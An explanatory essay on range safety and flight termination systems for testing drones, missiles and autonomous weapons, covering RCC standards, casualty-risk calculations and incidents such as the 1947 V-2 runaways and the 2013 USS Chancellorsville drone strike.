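# Flight termination systems and range safety in testing autonomous weapons

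## How a test range stops a vehicle that goes wrong

A flight termination system (FTS) is the equipment on board a missile, rocket or drone that ends its flight when a test goes wrong. It may set off an explosive charge, shut down the engine, move the control surfaces so that the vehicle falls, or open a parachute. An FTS is one tool of range safety, the work of keeping tests on a range from harming people or property. American range safety practice goes back to the late 1940s, when two captured German V-2 rockets fired by the US Army from White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico came down near towns within two weeks of each other.

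### The runaway of May 1947

On 29 May 1947 the Army launched a modified V-2, the first test vehicle of a missile project named Hermes II. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020), a faulty gyroscope turned it south at high altitude, and it came down in Mexico, 1.5 miles south of Ciudad Juárez. The next day's *El Paso Times*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Remember the Time We Bombed Mexico with German Rockets*, put the impact three and a half miles south of the business district, so the two distances may be measured from different points. The rocket narrowly missed a dump where mining companies kept powder and dynamite. NASA records no damage or injuries.

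Engineers at White Sands had already fitted the V-2 with a radio receiver that cut off its fuel on a signal from the ground. Operators had used it on the first flight there, in April 1946, when a steering vane broke and the rocket flew erratically for 19 seconds. On the Juárez flight the cut-off had little or no effect, apparently because the rocket changed course when its fuel was almost gone. Once the engine stops, a rocket coasts like a thrown stone, and the distance it coasts grows with the square of its speed (ignoring the air and the curve of the earth). At the same angle of climb, a rocket whose fuel is cut at half its normal final speed covers about a quarter of the distance, but one cut off at 95 per cent of that speed still covers about 90 per cent.

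White Eagle Aerospace's *Errant Arrow* gives another version of the story, in which a project scientist physically held back the safety officer who wanted to end the flight. The museum's account does not support this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Even so, any range has to settle this kind of conflict in advance, because the people who built a vehicle want it to keep flying.

The Army suspended firings until the Chief of Ordnance was assured that it could control future missiles. The museum's *A Brief History of White Sands Proving Ground, 1941-1965* (2020) gives a second reason for the suspension, which is that another V-2 had landed near Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 15 May. Hermes II did not fly again for more than a year. Herbert Karsch, the flight safety officer, worked out a better system during that time, which Time's *Safety Man*, an article from the V-2 years, describes. Two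 observers followed each rocket by telescope, one tracking its east-west motion and the other its north-south motion. Each telescope had a screen in front of it marked with curved lines, and a rocket that crossed a line was probably on its way out of the range, which measured 90 by 35 miles. Karsch could then send one signal to cut the fuel or, in bad cases, another to blow off the nose, which spoiled the rocket's streamlining and could bring it down close by at low speed. He later received an "impact predictor", an analogue computer that used the tracking data to show continuously where the rocket would land.

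### Who does what

The range commander has final authority for safety on a US military range, and a Department of Defense instruction makes the commander responsible for the safe conduct of every mission. The commander may accept a risk above the usual limits if the mission and the national need warrant it, but must document the decision, preferably before the flight. The range safety officer, who works under the commander, decides during a test whether to terminate the flight. Before the flight, a range safety office reviews the design of the termination system, attends the tests of its parts and rules on any departure from the requirements.

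The range user, meaning the programme or company whose vehicle is being tested, designs the termination system and has to prove to the safety office that it works, then gives up control of it. Under the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025), range staff operate the control consoles during countdown and flight, and the user may do nothing that would activate the system without the range staff's approval. This arrangement prevents a project scientist from overruling the safety officer, as one may have done in 1947.

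American test ranges agree on common standards through the Range Commanders Council, which publishes them in a numbered series. RCC 319 sets the design and testing rules for termination equipment, and it applies only after the safety office has decided that a vehicle needs a termination system. RCC 321, *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), helps with the risk decision for missiles, rockets and artillery, and RCC 323, *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), does the same for drones. Both are advisory, and each range writes what it accepts into its own regulations. A termination system approved by one range may therefore have to meet new requirements at another that took no part in the original agreement.

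### One test from start to finish

Suppose that a company brings a new jet-powered drone to a desert range for an early flight.

The range first marks out a hazard area, the cleared ground, sea and air into which the vehicle or its debris may fall. Staff watch the land or fence it off to confirm that it is empty, and keep aircraft not involved in the test out of the airspace above. If every possible impact lies inside this area, the range has achieved containment. The Range Commanders Council wants all ranges to aim for complete containment, and the commander may authorise a calculated risk to people only if the mission cannot be flown that way. Showing that nobody is underneath also usually takes less data and simpler assumptions than working out how many people a crash might injure.

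Staff next set the boundary at which the range safety officer will act. They place it inside the edge of the hazard area because a drone with a dead engine still has speed and height, and wind can carry the wreckage further. They have to assume the worst wind. They also allow for the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide, and the time the command needs to take effect. At 200 metres per second, a vehicle travels 600 metres during a three-second delay. A faster vehicle therefore has less usable room on the same range.

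During the flight, the range tracks the drone with its own instruments and receives data from the vehicle about its condition. The FTS, the tracking instruments and the data link make up what the Council calls a flight safety system. The range needs position data that does not depend on the drone's navigation system, because a vehicle with a navigation fault can report a plausible position while flying somewhere else. For a rocket, staff watch the predicted point of impact, which Karsch's computer gave him, more closely than the present position.

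The decision should involve as little improvisation as possible. The commander, or an official with delegated authority, approves the mission rules beforehand, including the conditions for termination, and the officer applies them. Sometimes that means waiting after the first sign of trouble. In November 1946 a V-2 began to gyrate violently just after launch and then steadied at only 300 feet. Cutting the fuel then could have dropped it on the part of the post where people lived and worked. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum, the operators waited until it had passed that area before they cut the fuel.

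A drone can lose its radio connection to its operators, a problem known as lost link. Many drones respond with a stored routine that flies them home or to some preset place. The drone may recover by itself, but for a time nobody is directing it, so the Range Commanders Council expects the range to verify before the flight that the routine will keep the vehicle inside its assigned airspace.

If the drone heads for the boundary and does not turn back, the officer sends the command. Termination by radio command from a person on the ground is called command destruct, even when nothing explodes. For an aircraft, the better method is often to move the control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. The action must be irreversible because the boundary is calculated from how the vehicle falls, and a vehicle that regained control halfway down could end up almost anywhere.

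The command may also fail to arrive. A range can guard against this with a fail-safe design, in which loss of signal or power triggers a preset action such as termination, or with an autonomous flight termination system (AFTS), in which an on-board computer applies preset rules and ends the flight without waiting for the ground. With a fail-safe design, however, a radio fault can bring down a healthy vehicle. A hardware fault can also destroy a healthy vehicle. In June 1951 a short circuit set off the explosive charge on a V-2 when the rocket had risen perhaps six inches, and the rocket fell back and blew up. The charge was meant to break up the rocket on its way down so that the instruments would survive, but a charge fitted for safety can go off early in the same way.

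After a successful termination the wreckage lies on empty ground, the company has lost a drone, and the investigation can start.

### Why empty ground matters so much

When a range cannot clear all the land below, it has to estimate the harm. The usual measure is expected casualties, the average number of people seriously injured or killed per flight or flight hour, computed before the test. In general the analyst multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would injure and adds up the results. In the simplest case of a crash at a random point on the route, this comes to

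expected casualties per flight hour = P × A × D

where P is the probability of a crash in an hour of flight, A is the area in which the crash would seriously injure anyone present, and D is the number of people per unit of area. Take some invented figures: one crash in 1,000 hours, an area of 200 square metres, and 50 people per square kilometre, all out of doors. A crash then injures 0.01 people on average, and the result is 0.00001 casualties per flight hour, or one in 100,000 hours. A real analysis also has to deal with buildings, the pattern of the debris and the difference between towns and open country along the route.

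If nobody is below the vehicle, D is zero, and so is the product, whatever the value of P. A range in an uninhabited area can therefore fly a vehicle that its staff know very little about. This helps with new designs, for which P is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. The Range Commanders Council warns that experimental vehicles with few flight hours may have unidentified hazards and may behave unexpectedly.

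A termination system lets a range safely test a vehicle with enough fuel to leave the empty area. The range needs to show that a much simpler device will stop the vehicle when it goes wrong, rather than that the vehicle will never go wrong. Engineers can test a receiver, a battery and an explosive charge far more thoroughly than they can test everything a new aircraft might do. This seems to me the best argument for the approach, and it gets stronger as the software on board gets harder to predict.

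### Autonomy in flying and in choosing targets

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many vehicles that people call autonomous do not meet this definition. A drone may take off, follow a route, avoid other aircraft and land by itself while a person picks every target. Even a gun bolted to the deck of a ship can be an autonomous weapon if its computer selects the targets.

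Range safety developed to deal with errors of flight. Even the rules in RCC 319 for "autonomously piloted vehicles" are about steering. RCC 319 requires such a vehicle to have a dedicated termination link and to stay inside the evacuated area if that link is lost. A steering error shows up on a tracking display, because the vehicle is somewhere it should not be or is about to be. An error in choosing a target may not show up there, since a weapon can dive on the wrong vehicle while well inside its boundary and with every system healthy. To prevent that, the officer would have to know which object the weapon has selected, recognise the mistake and still have time to act, and the boundary on the map doesn't help with any of these. The usual protection on a range is again to keep people away, so that the wrong target is at worst a piece of equipment.

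Both kinds of error are tolerable in testing because the ground below is empty and the user can replace the vehicle. When in doubt, the range safety officer can therefore destroy it. In war there are people below, some of them civilians or on the weapon's own side, and a commander who destroys the weapon may lose the defence or the attack that depended on it. The cases ahead consider what remains of the safety case when neither condition holds.

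## When a test drone needs a termination system: RCC 323 and RCC 321

An FTS adds weight, takes time to test and can bring down a healthy vehicle, so a range has good reason not to require one on every drone. RCC 323, from the Range Commanders Council, sets out how a range commander should answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" It uses five criteria: risk management, casualty expectation, property damage, midair collision and the adequacy of safeguards. None of them requires an FTS on every drone. A range needs one, or some other safeguard, when the hazard analysis shows the need for it or when the drone would otherwise fail one of the criteria.

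The criteria apply to experimental and test drones, which have no airworthiness certificate for the commander to rely on instead. They do not cover expendable target drones, ballistic missiles or aircraft certified as airworthy. Nor do they cover small drones and model aircraft flown under the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. RCC 323 is advisory, and even where it says "must", a range may use another equally safe method or grant a waiver.

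The June 2018 edition of RCC 323 appears to be current. The Range Commanders Council's online index, as of August 2026, lists the document without an edition number, but when the Council revised RCC 321 in November 2023, it still referred readers to the 2018 edition for drones.

### The five criteria

Under the risk management criterion, the range user lists the hazards and how the team will control them. The list has to cover single faults that would bring the drone down, faults that would disable several parts at once, software, training, and anything specific to the range. The user estimates how severe and how likely each hazard is, and does so again if the test moves to another range. If the user's analysis is not good enough, safety staff may do their own. During the test, safety monitors must have the power to stop it.

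The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), written for the previous edition, ranks remedies for hazards. The best is to remove the hazard by changing the design or the test, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. An FTS is a safety device, so the team should consider flying somewhere empty first.

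The casualty criterion covers people on the ground and is the main factor in deciding whether a drone needs an FTS. Under the simpler property criterion, the range identifies places where a crash would have unacceptable results, such as fuel depots, power plants, ammunition stores and satellite antennas, and chooses a route that avoids them, especially during take-off, landing and unusual manoeuvres. This needs a separate check because hazardous sites are often built away from people, so a route that avoids towns may cross them. The runaway V-2 of 1947 narrowly missed such a site.

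To prevent midair collisions, a range can give the drone its own airspace, or let it share restricted airspace if the team makes up for the drone's limited ability to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA has to approve flights outside such airspace. The main difficulty in avoiding a collision is the short time available. The 2001 supplement cites an FAA estimate that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, choose a direction and turn away. Two jets closing at 900 knots have about 20 seconds if they get a warning at five miles. A drone operator who has to type in a new waypoint and wait for a satellite to relay it can easily use up the remaining 7.5 seconds or so. An FTS can stop a drone from leaving its own airspace, but it does little to prevent a collision with another aircraft that enters it.

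The range needs evidence that each safeguard it relies on works. For an FTS, that evidence is usually compliance with RCC 319. Other devices may meet their own reliability standard, or the team may test them and check them before the flight. A software safeguard, such as the routine that flies a drone home after it loses its link, needs a hazard analysis under an approved software safety programme. The range also has to review its own tracking, cameras and radio monitoring. The Range Commanders Council warns that new high-performance drones may exceed a range's ability to provide an extra layer of safety.

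### Three routes to approval

Under the Council's general rule, a drone test may pose no more risk to people on the ground than a test or operation of a piloted aircraft. A range can satisfy the rule by containment, calculation or qualitative judgment.

Under containment, the drone flies only over ground the range has verified is empty. Whether it needs an FTS depends on whether it could leave that area. The 2001 supplement suggests comparing the drone's maximum range with the distance to the edge of the area, and looking for faults, such as a stuck control or lost link, that could take it there. A drone that would run out of fuel before reaching the edge needs no FTS for containment. A long and good flight record can also reduce the need.

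If the drone has to fly over people, the range can calculate expected casualties, which must be below one per million flight hours. The Council took this limit from piloted aviation. When Congress authorised a missile range in 1949, test flights would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead", according to the legislative record. The Council concedes that this sentence was meant to calm public fears, not to set a standard, so it also looked at accident records. Between 1980 and 1998, crashes of US Navy aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people outside the aircraft per million flight hours. Some of the dead were military staff working near aircraft, as in an accident on a carrier deck in 1981, so the average probably overstates the risk to people who live under a flight path. One per million is therefore a plausible limit, but other limits would also fit the data.

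The limit has since become stricter, although the number is the same. The 2001 supplement counts only deaths, while the 2018 edition of RCC 323 also counts serious injuries.

The range uses the qualitative route when it can neither contain the hazard nor calculate the risk. The text is slightly inconsistent about these conditions. The introduction to the casualty criteria gives them together, while the detailed section lists them as alternatives and adds a third, a compelling need for the test data. The same section prohibits any hazardous test without a compelling need, so in practice the commander has to determine that one exists. The commander must also understand the limits of the analysis and accept the remaining risk. A new design that has to leave the empty area will often need this route, because it lacks the flight hours for a risk calculation.

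### A worked example

The formula in the 2001 supplement multiplies the product of crash rate, lethal area and population density by two more factors. The first is the probability that a person hit by the drone will die, which analysts usually set at 1. The second is a shelter factor between 0 and 1, which accounts for the protection that buildings and cars give. Cautious analysts set this at 1 too, which assumes that everybody is outdoors. The analyst calculates this product for each segment of the route and adds up the results.

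In an invented example, a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours, has a lethal area of 0.0001 square kilometres (100 square metres), and flies over 50 people per square kilometre. Both extra factors are 1.

0.001 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.000005 casualties per flight hour

This is five casualties per million hours, or five times the limit.

Rerouting the same drone over land with 8 people per square kilometre lowers the risk to 0.8 casualties per million hours, which passes. The range could also lower the average to 0.5 by flying the drone over empty desert for nine hours and over the original area for one. But a low average is not enough, because the Council also wants routes to avoid towns, schools, hospitals and similar places where the risk at that moment would exceed the acceptable level.

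An FTS does not make the engine or the software more reliable, so if the range safety officer uses it over the same 50 people per square kilometre, the wreckage falls among them and the rate is still about five casualties per million hours. An FTS helps when the planned route is over empty ground and the danger is that the drone will fly away from it. Suppose that half of this drone's failures send it towards the settled area, where it would crash without an FTS, causing 2.5 casualties per million hours. If an FTS stops 999 of every 1,000 such runaways over empty ground, the figure falls to 0.0025. The 999 in 1,000 is the reliability goal that RCC 319 sets for the equipment, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the officer acts too late.

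An FTS can also shrink the lethal area, which the supplement calculates from the drone's length and wingspan plus a one-foot margin on every side. For a drone that glides in, the analyst adds the distance it covers in the last six feet of descent and the distance it slides before stopping. A drone 8 metres long with a 10-metre wingspan has a lethal area of about 90 square metres if it falls straight down. If it glides 27 metres during the last six feet of descent and slides another 60, the area is about 1,000 square metres. A termination system that prevents gliding therefore reduces the number of people in the way as well as the distance the wreckage travels.

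The supplement lists other remedies for a drone that exceeds the limit. The range can clear people from the area, slow the drone's fall with a parachute, fly when most people are indoors, check whether the assumed crash rate is right, ask the commander for a waiver, or cancel the flight.

### Drones with few flight hours

All these figures depend on the crash rate, which nobody knows for a new drone. The 2001 supplement has a table for estimating it from hours flown without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of those hours, which gives 0.3 per hour after 10 hours, 0.03 after 100 and 0.01 after 300.

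The drone in the example would meet the limit on its original route if it crashed less than once in 5,000 hours. To show this from flight hours alone, the team would need about 15,000 hours without a failure, or more than 20 months of continuous flight, so a range cannot expect this evidence for a prototype. The table also assumes that the drone and flight conditions stay the same, which the supplement warns may not be true during early tests.

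RCC 323 has a separate provision for "epistemic" hazards, which come from a lack of knowledge. Engineers who know how often a type of bearing fails can calculate the chance of another failure, but they cannot do this for a fault that nobody has thought of. RCC 323 therefore has the team begin with outcomes instead of causes. The team lists possible outcomes, such as the drone leaving the range, and identifies any that lack an adequate barrier or fallback plan. It can then prepare a plan, change or drop the test, or have the authorised official accept the risk of that specific outcome.

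The provision seems well suited to learned software, meaning flight software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules a programmer wrote, although RCC 323 does not mention such software. Engineers can go through the code and parts of a conventional autopilot and list how each might fail. They can't make a comparable list for a trained network, and a network that has flown well in calm air may not do so in a violent manoeuvre in gusts. Retraining also changes the system, so hours flown with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. If the team updates the software every week, it may never collect 300 hours on any one version.

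The team can still list the outcomes, and an independent FTS guards against the drone leaving the range, whatever the cause. An attack on the wrong target belongs on the list too, although an FTS offers little protection against that. Safeguard software requires a hazard analysis, which is also a reason to keep the fly-home routine separate from the learned part.

### Individual and collective risk

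RCC 323 has a single numerical limit for casualties, which applies to everyone on the ground combined. For missiles, rockets and artillery, RCC 321 has one limit for the risk to any individual and another for the collective risk, the total over everyone exposed. In the standard's notation, 1E−6 means one in a million.

| Group | Individual probability of casualty, per mission | Expected casualties, per mission | Expected casualties, per year |
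|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1E−6 | 100E−6 | 3000E−6 |
| Mission-essential and neighbouring operations personnel | 10E−6 | 300E−6 | 30000E−6 |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people who know about the test and have other necessary work nearby. A separate passage sets a limit of 200E−6 per mission on the collective risk to them alone. Ranges that also calculate the risk of death have advisory limits for the public of 0.1E−6 for an individual and 30E−6 expected deaths per mission. For personnel, the limit on expected deaths per mission is 300E−6, the same as the limit on casualties, so it adds no further restriction.

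A test can meet one of the two limits and exceed the other. If a launch exposes a single farmer to a risk of 50E−6, the expected casualties are also 50E−6, which is within the collective limit, but the farmer's own risk is 50 times too high. If it exposes 1,000 people to 0.5E−6 each, each person's risk is within the individual limit, but the expected casualties are 500E−6, five times the collective limit. The individual limit keeps a range from exposing a few people to a large risk, while the collective limit keeps it from spreading small risks over so many people that someone is likely to be hurt eventually. A further criterion restricts accidents that would injure many people at once, for example on a ship or an airliner.

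The collective limit for the public in RCC 321 is numerically 100 times the limit for drones in RCC 323, but the public limit covers a whole mission and the drone limit covers one flight hour. A ten-hour drone flight exactly at the RCC 323 limit would produce 10E−6 expected casualties, a tenth of what a rocket launch may produce in a few minutes. The annual limit restricts frequent launches, since 30 missions at the full public limit would use it up.

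These numbers are inexact. The Range Commanders Council says the 90 per cent confidence bounds on the risk of a rocket launch can span several orders of magnitude. Analysts may leave out the uncertainty only if the calculated risk is below a third of the collective limit. Even when the calculated risk is low, the Council recommends keeping people away or using a flight safety system, in case somebody has underestimated a probability or modelled a failure badly. By that reasoning, a range might want an FTS even on a drone that passes the calculation, because the calculation could be wrong.

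### Why a range cannot always destroy the vehicle

Some test drones carry no FTS, because they cannot reach anyone or because the expected casualties are low enough without one. Others carry an FTS that the range cannot use when it is needed.

Distance can put a drone out of reach of a conventional termination signal, which travels in a straight line from a transmitter on the ground until the curve of the earth blocks it. A drone at 10,000 metres drops below the radio horizon after about 400 kilometres, and one at 100 metres after about 40. Hills and buildings can block the signal sooner.

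The command may also do harm even when the drone receives it. An officer who ends a flight over a town drops the drone on the town. RCC 321's rules for missiles and rockets treat termination as a source of risk in its own right. A range should check beforehand that following its termination rules would not create an unacceptable danger. The official who approves the mission should see the expected casualties both if the officer terminates the flight and if the FTS fails.

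The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008) describes how the Council's range safety group looked for alternatives to destroying a drone. The group wanted them for drones flying over populated areas or beyond line of sight, and for drones reliable enough that an FTS seemed unnecessary but some control was still desirable. The officer might reset the flight computer, send a new route, change the altitude or override the controls. An errant drone could return to base, or circle a preset point while people on the ground worked out what to do.

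The group examined more than 60 communication systems. No ground-based system met the requirements, and satellites in medium and high orbits caused too much delay. The group chose Iridium, a network of 66 satellites in low orbit, and a contractor built a prototype in two years. In a demonstration, engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California sent termination and other commands to a drone over Patuxent River in Maryland. The two-way link also let them monitor the drone's condition.

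The link, however, did not meet RCC 319's requirement of 99.9 per cent availability. In more than 103 hours of testing over about five months, the airborne unit was available 96.61 per cent of the time. Outages totalled three and a half hours, when the requirement would have allowed about six minutes. The ground station recorded only 1.15 hours of outage, because notice of a lost connection reached it late. For more than two hours, therefore, an officer might have believed that a command would get through when it would not.

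Commands could also arrive up to four seconds late when the network was busy, so the range would have to widen its safety margin to match. The engineers could have cut the delay to about 0.6 seconds by giving up guaranteed delivery, and the ground station could have made up for this by repeating each command until the drone acknowledged it. New software for restoring lost connections improved availability in a single 24-hour test. The Range Commanders Council called the prototype a success but said its problems needed correcting before operational use. The measurements were taken on the Iridium network of nearly twenty years ago, and a newer network may well do better.

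Even with a perfect satellite link, a drone can obey an order to turn back only if it can still steer, and an FTS is meant for a drone that cannot. Rerouting suits a working drone on a bad course, or one whose operators have lost their own link. If the flight controls fail over a city, the officer has no good command to send, and the safety of the people below depends on the range having judged correctly, before the flight, that the drone was reliable enough to fly there.

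## The target drone that struck USS Chancellorsville in 2013

On 16 November 2013, a target drone flew into the side of the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, California, and started a fire in the ship's main computer room. Controllers ashore had ordered the drone to turn away, but it continued toward the ship. The US Navy had flown drones of this family since 1968. The ship carried a gun built to shoot down incoming missiles. Navy investigators reported in March 2014, and USNI News (2014) published their report that June.

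### A run straight at the ship

Chancellorsville had recently received new software for Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. The crew was taking the ship through combat system qualification trials, according to The Aviationist's *Revenge of the Drones* (2013). That day they were running a tracking exercise, in which the crew follows a target on radar without shooting at it. The target was a BQM-74E, a bright orange, 455-pound jet drone about 13 feet long that resembles a small cruise missile. A team at Point Mugu controlled it by radio.

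NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the team launched the drone directly at the ship and planned to turn it away before it arrived. Containment could not protect the crew of about 300, because a range can clear the sea of every vessel except the one whose radar it is testing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier that day | The control system fails or behaves abnormally several times. The team at Point Mugu carries on and does not tell the ship. |
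| During the run | The team orders the drone to turn away. It does not respond. |
| Before impact | The ship's close-in gun recommends firing. Its operator calls this out, but nobody gives the order. |
| 13:14:00 | The drone hits the ship's port side. |
| 13:14:17 | The test conductor calls "Rogue Drone". |
| 13:27 | The fire is out. |

The two exact times come from the investigation, as quoted in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on a blog highly critical of the Navy. The Navy first said the impact happened at about 1:25 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone malfunctions during Navy training exercise, injuring 2* (2013), but the investigators' time is probably more accurate.

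Accounts also differ on who should have raised the alarm. NBC San Diego blames people on board for the missing "rogue drone" alert. According to the quoted timings, however, the test conductor gave the alert, and a commenter on the blog post says the ship was waiting for it from Point Mugu. An Associated Press report carried by Claims Journal (2014) also says that Point Mugu was slow to react. The range therefore seems responsible for the late warning, although the crew could have acted without it.

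The drone punched a hole about three feet wide and sprayed jet fuel through the computer room, where a sailor and five contractors were working. The fuel ignited. Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) describes how the sailor, David Gentry, got the contractors out and began fighting the fire despite second-degree burns on his hand and arm. The crew brought the flames under control with hoses, but the water started new electrical fires because they had not yet cut the power. Two sailors suffered burns, and nobody died. Repairs took about six months and cost about $30 million. In 1983, a target drone struck the frigate Antrim and killed a civilian.

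Gentry called the hit a million-to-one chance. Nearly everyone in the exercise seems to have agreed. Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote that they considered a hit extremely remote. That would be reasonable for a drone that fails over open sea and comes down at random, but a drone flying straight at a ship can hit it by staying on course. The chance of a hit is then roughly the chance that the turn fails multiplied by the chance that nobody stops the drone. To use invented figures, if the turn failed once in 100 runs and people caught nine failures out of ten, a drone would hit a ship about once in 1,000 runs. Odds of a million to one are hard to believe when the control system has already failed several times in one day.

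The range could have lowered the risk by aiming the drone well to one side of the ship, so that it would have missed even if it failed to turn. That would have made the test somewhat less realistic, because a real missile flies at the ship. Realism was the reason for the run, so the right choice is not obvious.

### Ways of stopping the drone

The controllers commanded the drone to turn, but the command failed. The BQM-74E normally comes down by parachute so that the Navy can reuse it. Neither NBC San Diego nor Navy Matters mentions a separate termination receiver on the drone, a preset response to a lost link, or an attempt to open the parachute. Their accounts therefore leave it unclear whether the controllers tried anything else.

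If the parachute command went through the same control system as the turn command, the same fault could have blocked both. A termination receiver with its own radio link, the kind RCC 319 calls for, should have kept working despite a fault in the control network. A fail-safe that triggers on loss of signal might also have helped, but only against some faults. It would not act if the drone still received a signal while the commands themselves were lost or delayed.

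Another commenter on the blog says that the Navy's supersonic targets fly pre-programmed paths under strict termination rules, while controllers fly the BQM-74 by hand. If this is right, the Navy was more careful with its faster targets, although the slower BQM-74 could also hurt people. At top speed, its kinetic energy is about equal to the energy in 1.7 kilograms of TNT, not counting its fuel.

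The ship carried its own defence, the Phalanx close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last part of their approach. The system produced an alert recommending fire, but under the ship's procedures only the captain, the tactical action officer or the air warfare coordinator could authorise it. The gun's operator reported the alert aloud in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat, but did not pass it over the internal control net. The air warfare coordinator heard the report and did not act on it.

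Firing at the drone also carried risks. According to one of the commenters, the destroyer John Paul Jones was on the range at the same time, and stray rounds could have reached it. Investigators also found a widespread belief in the fleet that shooting a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would send damaging shrapnel into the ship, and they recommended analysing the real risk. A rough calculation suggests this belief was too pessimistic. An object falling from 100 metres reaches the sea in about 4.5 seconds. At the drone's top speed, it would travel about 1.2 kilometres (two-thirds of a nautical mile) in that time, and air resistance would shorten the distance. Some fragments could fly further, but most of the wreckage from a hit at two nautical miles should fall well short of the ship.

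### Faults known before the launch

NBC San Diego reports that equipment malfunctions were the main cause of the crash. According to passages quoted by Navy Matters, somebody had configured the control system incorrectly, which greatly increased the number of messages on its network and made it unstable. The system also used a congested band of radio frequencies, where interference could make drones difficult to control. The malfunctions were thus at least partly the result of a mistake in setting up working equipment, which a better drone would not have prevented.

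The controllers knew enough about the earlier failures to stop the exercise, but they launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship. A warning might have changed how the crew interpreted the approaching drone. Harris questioned whether the team could adequately serve Pacific Fleet ships.

On the ship, the failure was one of procedure as well as judgment. The exercise script had no steps for engaging a drone with the close-in gun, or for checking whether the target was still approaching after the point where it should have turned. When the drone failed to turn, the officers had to work out what was happening and what they were allowed to do as the jet drone approached. Harris took administrative action against the captain and three others, and faulted the captain for not using every tool he had to protect the ship. That seems fair as a matter of naval responsibility, but it does not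 explain why several trained people let the same drone come in.

Their screens provide part of the explanation. On earlier runs, the symbol for a drone would sometimes "coast", continuing towards the ship on the display after the real drone had turned away. The blog treats this as evidence of a delay in the Aegis radar. A commenter who describes himself as a retired systems engineer, with no experience of Aegis, gives a more convincing explanation. Tracking software has built-in assumptions about how an incoming missile moves. A sudden reversal doesn't fit them, so the software loses the drone and extends its old path for a while in case the drone reappears there.

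On either account, the operators had previously seen a harmless drone's symbol approach the ship. This time the symbol was accurate, but it looked the same. The blog suggests drawing a lost target as a growing circle covering everywhere it might be, so that operators could see that its position was an estimate. The gun's alert may have had a similar problem. If the gun recommended firing on every direct run, the crew had little reason to treat this alert differently.

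### How many seconds people need

A BQM-74E flying at its top sea-level speed of 515 knots covers 265 metres per second, or one nautical mile in about seven seconds. The accounts of the investigation in Navy Matters and NBC San Diego do not give the drone's speed on this run or the distance at which it should have turned, so the calculation below uses the top speed and several possible distances.

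The first step, noticing that the drone has not turned, takes time even with a perfect radar. Suppose a working drone turns at 2 g, meaning its wings carry twice its weight. At 515 knots, its heading changes by less than 4 degrees per second. Three seconds into the turn, it has turned 11 degrees and moved about 75 metres sideways. Before then, a controller who judges the drone by its track can hardly tell a failed turn from a successful one, and a display that updates late or coasts will add to the delay.

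The remaining steps are the delays that a range allows for whenever it sets a boundary, but here the drone has to be in the sea before it reaches the ship. The time budget below uses invented but plausible times for the human steps and the equipment.

| Step | Seconds | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| See that the drone has not turned | 5 | 1.3 km |
| Rule out a display error and repeat the turn command | 8 | 2.1 km |
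| Decide to terminate and give the order | 4 | 1.1 km |
| Signal arrives and equipment acts | 2 | 0.5 km |
| Drone falls from 100 metres | 4.5 | 1.2 km |
| Total | 23.5 | 6.2 km |

The whole sequence takes 23.5 seconds and covers 3.4 nautical miles. If the drone was due to turn three miles from the ship, the team has only 21 seconds, and the wreckage can still hit the ship. At five miles, the team has 35 seconds, which leaves more than 11 to spare. A faster radio would not help much, because people use 17 of the 23.5 seconds. A rule fixed in advance would help more. If the script had required the team to terminate whenever the drone was still inbound five seconds after the turn command, it would have saved most of the next 12 seconds.

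The real team was slower than the hypothetical one. If it ordered the turn at three miles and the drone was at top speed, the order came 21 seconds before the impact and the "Rogue Drone" call came 17 seconds after it. A team that takes those 38 seconds to recognise the problem, plus 6.5 seconds for the equipment to respond and the drone to fall, has to order the turn at least 6.4 miles out. Some of the controllers may have realised before the radio call that they had lost the drone, but the crew could not act on that until they were told. Harris wrote that false confidence in the system slowed both recognition and action.

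Even a perfectly reliable termination system would therefore have made no difference if somebody had triggered it only at the time of the call. Such a system protects people only if every earlier step is finished in time, including someone recognizing that something is wrong. Some rockets now decide to terminate without a person, which eliminates several of those steps.

Recognising a problem also depends on knowing what the drone should be doing. Chancellorsville's controllers knew because the turn was planned, but such knowledge may become less common. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025) reports that Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones with autonomy software on the same range in August 2025. One demonstrated the control laws that the autonomy builds on, and the other added autonomous behaviours. When software chooses the manoeuvres, a controller may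 have no planned turn to compare with the track, and a fixed boundary becomes the clearer test.

### A helicopter and a boat with more time

On 2 August 2010 the operator of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, lost the data link during a flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. A software fault kept the helicopter from landing by itself as it should have, and it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around Washington, as Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports. The operators regained contact and ordered it to land at Webster Field, an outlying part of the Patuxent River naval air station. The Navy corrected the fault but kept its Fire Scouts grounded during the investigation.

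The Fire Scout's fallback was a routine in its own software, and that routine also failed when the link was lost. At an assumed 80 knots, the aircraft would take about 15 minutes to fly 23 miles, which gave the operators time to restore the link or warn other aircraft. They still depended on the link coming back, which nobody could guarantee. *Flying* mentions no separate termination system.

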